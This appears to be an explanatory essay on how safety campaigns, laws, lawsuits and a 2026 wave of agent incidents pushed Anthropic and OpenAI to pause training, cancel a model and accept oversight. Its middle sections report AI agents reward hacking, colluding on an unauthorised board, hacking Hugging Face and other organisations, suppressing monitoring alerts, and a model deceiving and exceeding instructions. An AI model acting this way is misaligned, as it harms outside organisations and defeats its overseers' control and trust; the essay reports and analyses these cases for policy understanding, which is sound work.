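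Zarkesh had already predicted the harder problem, which is that there will be reasonable arguments against any limit and Anthropic may not be able to separate them from its commercial interests. Kaplan's objections are good, but they would also be convenient for a company that didn't want to stop. OpenAI has the same problem. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may have proposed a measure it expects to suit its own position.

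Anthropic also has reasons to distrust OpenAI that don't depend on its self-image. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and OpenAI later fell far short of its promise to the Superalignment team. Anthropic could be biased against OpenAI and still be right that it is unreliable. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its embedded evaluators and its recent delay, and wants it to question its beliefs rather than shut down.

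Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead in AI by 2028, partly to avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. A long lead would give American labs time to slow down. Bostrom gave the same reason for wanting the leading project to have a comfortable margin. But China's government could reasonably see an American campaign for such a lead as a reason to hurry.

Even labs that trusted each other could face legal obstacles to cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may stop American labs from testing models together or sharing information, even when this would clearly help. Antitrust authorities usually look for agreements between competitors to delay their products. Limits that each lab adopted separately might be easier to defend, but each lab would then have to rely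 on the others to keep theirs. Lawfare describes the result as a collective action problem in which every lab may think it is the careful one and therefore conclude that it should continue.

Nate Soares thinks safety-minded labs owe the world more than careful racing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

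### What would settle the argument?

Nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI, but better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Rivals' internal records would help most with m. If OpenAI or Google repeatedly moved launch dates or cut tests because of Anthropic, the critics would have a much stronger case. ChatGPT's launch is one reported example. If the records showed that the two companies worried mainly about each other or about Chinese labs, Anthropic's effect would look small. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show that such records can become public.

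Embedded evaluators could help measure how much safer the careful lab is. They would need the same access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would have to ask how often each lab skipped a planned test, how long it took to fix a known problem, and whether it delayed anything while fixing it. Similar answers from all three would mean that it matters little which one leads.

Amodei's case for the Race to the Top would be easier to check if he listed the practices he says rivals copied, with company names and dates. Researchers could then see whether labs that compete with Anthropic for staff adopted these practices sooner than labs that rarely do. Practices that no government was asking for would be the most informative.

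Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run is a small natural experiment. If the company's presence makes its rivals hurry, they might hurry a little less when it slows down. Karnofsky would expect them to carry on as before. Six weeks is probably too short to tell, particularly since OpenAI might plan for Anthropic's return. A longer delay would be a much better test if both labs kept publishing their loss figures.

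The best test of Zarkesh's argument would be a limit that applied to Anthropic first. Suppose an outside body measured Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models and found that Anthropic had to stop while OpenAI could continue for two more months. To accept that limit, Anthropic would have to let a rival it distrusts take the lead, which Zarkesh thinks it would find hardest to do.

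## What has made labs accept costly changes?

No frontier lab has yet accepted a limit that would let a rival overtake it. But labs have given up smaller things they wanted, including weeks of training, a finished model and, in OpenAI's case, a plan to end its nonprofit's control. Safety researchers had asked for some of these concessions for years. Accidents, state attorneys general and customers also pushed the labs towards them, often at the same time.

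### The pause that no lab took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. They wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do this quickly.

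No lab paused in response to the letter. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. This conceded little, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and was busy selling it. Musk had incorporated xAI earlier in the month the letter was published. In September, when a six-month pause would have ended, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

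The labs did change their language. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but signing it did not commit them to anything.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that executives had told him privately they wanted to slow down but could not do it alone. The letter gave them no way to slow down together, and no one could punish a lab that ignored it. It may have made governments more interested in AI risk, since the White House commitments and the British AI summit both followed that year. But ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians, so the letter was at most part of the cause.

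### OpenAI's nonprofit stays in charge

Two years later, campaigners got a lab to change a much more valuable plan, and this time someone had the legal power to block the plan.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times what they put in for the first investors, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became enormously successful, but it was trying to build AGI, and succeeding could have left the nonprofit with most of the proceeds.

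In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses. The nonprofit would get shares and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control the company. Investors wanted the change, and those who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank later agreed to lead a larger investment, which could shrink by billions if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

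The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. Opponents therefore lobbied them as well as OpenAI. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and several law professors were among those who signed an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They used OpenAI's past statements to argue that nonprofit control existed to protect the public from a company racing for profit. Dozens of Californian charities also objected, though many were more worried that OpenAI would pay too little for assets that belonged to the public. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for those assets in February. OpenAI refused, but the offer made it harder to claim that the assets were worth much less.

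On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. In October the two states let the restructuring go ahead on agreed terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. The safety committee, led by Zico Kolter, can stop a release, and directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders, when deciding on safety and security.

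OpenAI gave up a plan to free itself from the nonprofit, but it also got much of what it wanted. Investors received ordinary shares, and the profit caps disappeared, so the nonprofit gave up its claim to nearly all the profits if the company became hugely successful. The Foundation and the company have mostly the same board members, so the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company very often.

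The attorneys general probably mattered most, because OpenAI could ignore an open letter but not them. If no safety researcher had spoken up, they would still have reviewed the deal, but they might have settled for a higher price for the nonprofit's assets, which was what many of the charities cared about. Former employees and safety campaigners insisted that the nonprofit keep control of OpenAI, and they are the most likely reason the issue stayed on the agenda.

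OpenAI treated its critics as a threat. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including the youth-led group Encode, to find out whether Musk was funding or directing them. Encode denied taking his money.

Musk's own lawsuit had more effect outside court than in it. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted this, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk owned a competitor by then, so OpenAI could easily present the suit as an attempt to slow a rival down.

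### Two California bills

Safety groups also tried to require costly changes by law. California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

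OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, and state senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, made many of them, including removing the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they had caused harm, unless the danger was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former lab employees urged Newsom to sign it, including some whose employers opposed it.

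Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could leave small but dangerous models unregulated. He then asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
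|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

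For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had already signed up to similar federal or European rules.

SB 53 was much easier for the labs to accept because the leading ones already published safety frameworks, and the bill added a legal duty to follow them. Lobbying had a large effect on how much California required of the labs, but without the safety groups there might have been no bill to lobby against. The groups' influence was slow, and they got the transparency they wanted but not most of the safeguards.

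### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in the summer of 2026 did more to interrupt training in a few weeks than any of these campaigns had. On 8 July, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents. It intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks.

Those agents started looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents ended up sharing a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been more interested in learning how OpenAI scored the test than in stealing the answers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help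 the other agents.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. The attack did little damage for its size, but it gave safety researchers an example of capable systems pursuing a badly specified goal and getting around the people in charge, which they had been warning about for years.

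OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on site and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem.

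They could therefore say a lot about what the agents had done and much less about why OpenAI's training had produced agents like that. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI made a real concession by letting outsiders in unusually early, but it kept control over what they looked into.

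OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own old test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced on 30 July that the review had found cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

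### Two labs stop some of their training

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

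Some of the costs were ongoing. OpenAI already monitored its most important training runs, but it now extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and all tests with tools, for its more capable models. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If those models used a quarter of its total computing power, for example, monitoring them would take about another 5% of the total. Three years earlier, OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and delivered far less. The percentages measure different things, and some of the monitoring predated the break-in, but OpenAI seems to have found it easier to expand its safety spending after the break-in than to keep its earlier promise.

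OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. A written safety policy therefore led directly to at least one expensive safeguard. Without the framework, OpenAI would still have had to deal with the break-in, but it would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from its other models.

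Some people credited the staff petition with slowing AI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The petition may have made pausing more respectable, but OpenAI did not mention it in explaining its decision. A source told Axios that the break-in had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

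*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI did little about the warnings but stopped training within weeks of the accident. This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison on this subject, and it suggests that good arguments are not enough.

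#### Anthropic's quieter sacrifices

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a similar response to the company's own incidents. Anthropic stopped outsiders' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were working.

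The post also describes steps Anthropic took before any of these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those it was using, and removed those environments until staff had fixed them.

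That month Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Its security team had decided that its defences were not keeping up with its models, which others might steal and which the company was using more and more on its own systems.

No public accident forced Anthropic to do these things, so they are better evidence of safety staff's influence than the August pauses. The decision to discard three days of training seems to have come directly from monitoring for a problem that alignment researchers had studied for years. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since customers don't want a model that cheats and the company doesn't want its most valuable asset stolen. It described most of this only after the summer's incidents, when it had strong reason to show how careful it had been.

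Casar (2026), a member of Congress, called Anthropic's answers about the incidents "insufficient" in a letter to Amodei. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

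### A model OpenAI would not release

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

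When OpenAI cancelled a finished model, it lost the work that went into it and the sales it expected, which was much more than it gave up by holding back GPT-2 in 2019. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Commercial interest could also explain much of the decision. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model's main selling point was to be its ability to handle tasks without human help. A business that gives such an agent access to its email and accounts needs to know that it will stay within its instructions. Releasing a model that did not, two months after the break-in and while California was investigating, would have been reckless even for a company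 that cared only about money.

Still, someone had to find the deception before customers did. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had spent years working out how to test for it, and those tests gave managers a reason to cancel. This kind of influence is modest but probably common. A company learns from safety research that its product is worse than it looks, then acts out of self-interest.

Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. An IPO delay is easier to accept when private investors will provide the money instead.

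### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to attribute to an accident. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei denied that any incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. In February, Jared Kaplan had said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training on its own (Fortune, 2026).

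By November, Anthropic had recently told investors that its models met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and many of its staff were openly worried. Amodei had also spent the autumn asking the whole industry to slow down, which he could hardly keep doing if Anthropic never slowed down itself. Safety researchers had some part in each of these changes.

But Anthropic also had less to lose by slowing down than before. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought safety problems had already delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as long as Anthropic's pause, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made their models harder to copy. If that is right, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training.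 Outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing how Anthropic used its computers. A third commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence, because other news could have moved the price that day, but people who think a listed company can never slow down would have expected the shares to fall sharply.

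Mowshowitz is only partly persuaded by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that it is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that aren't obvious from outside. The November delay could have been a voluntary sacrifice or a response to such circumstances. The reason would be much clearer if Anthropic extended a delay while OpenAI kept training.

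### A promise at the White House

President Trump responded to the summer's accidents by asking the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

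The signatories gave up very little. The accord sets no limit on training and has no penalties, and several of the companies were already working with outside evaluators. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord could become more important if the White House turns it into regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering this.

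The accord reflects some of the safety researchers' ideas, especially outside evaluation. But they had been promoting outside evaluation for years before a president took it up. The accidents made the US government want a response quickly, and the researchers had one ready that the companies could accept.

### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the binding agreement included security commitments, such as a committee to review the safety of each model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November.

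The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also says the company obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

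OpenAI said California was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The fines could be trivial. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, they would owe $400,000 in total. If a court instead counted, for example, the number of people misled, the sum could be far larger. The other remedies Bonta wants are probably a greater threat to OpenAI. They include giving up profits from the alleged violations and obeying court orders about how it tests its models, and OpenAI would find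 those orders harder to change than a safety policy.

Other states also pressed OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that wanted the company to account for the break-in. Lawsuits and investigations did not cause the August pauses, which came before Bonta announced his, but they gave OpenAI another reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

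Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety work. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Researchers who persuade a lab to publish such results may be helping to hold it to account in court. They may also find it harder to persuade the lab next time, because its lawyers will know that what it publishes can be used as evidence against it.

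### Did researchers decide what the accidents meant?

Safety researchers seem to have had rather little influence on when the biggest changes happened. Their 2023 letter did not lead to a pause, and OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored internal warnings until the break-in. Both labs probably would not have paused in August without the accidents. State officials kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control, and an unreliable agent would have been hard to sell. Only Anthropic's work in the spring and its November delay look like large sacrifices made mainly because people inside the lab were worried, and even those had commercial benefits.

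Researchers can fairly reply that a company may not understand an accident without their work. A company that had never heard of alignment could have treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary security failure, repaired the test environment, apologised and gone back to training. OpenAI instead stopped reinforcement learning, began to require more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and invited METR and Redwood to study what the agents had been trying to do. It could do this because researchers had already described the problem, built methods for reading a model's reasoning, and set up organisations that could investigate.

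"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned about reward hacking in 2016. Ten years later, both labs said it was part of what had gone wrong in training. Anthropic then tested the idea by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models behaved far less badly. The result gave the company a reason to fix its training as well as its security.

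This influence is valuable but easy to exaggerate. The labs employ many alignment researchers, who would have recognised reward hacking without outside advice. Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as its models, and in the three incidents it disclosed in July, a contractor's test environment had been left open to the internet by mistake. Better network settings would have prevented those incidents, regardless of how well anyone understood alignment.

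The researchers' explanation can also help a company in trouble. If a break-in shows that alignment is an unsolved problem for the whole field, it sounds less like the fault of one company that tested hacking agents carelessly. OpenAI leans toward this explanation in its answer to the lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports California's view that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

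Researchers had spent a decade publishing work on how a capable system might cheat, deceive its overseers or escape from a test, so OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. If Bonta wins, the company could end up paying more than it would have cost to follow the warnings its executives reportedly brushed aside.
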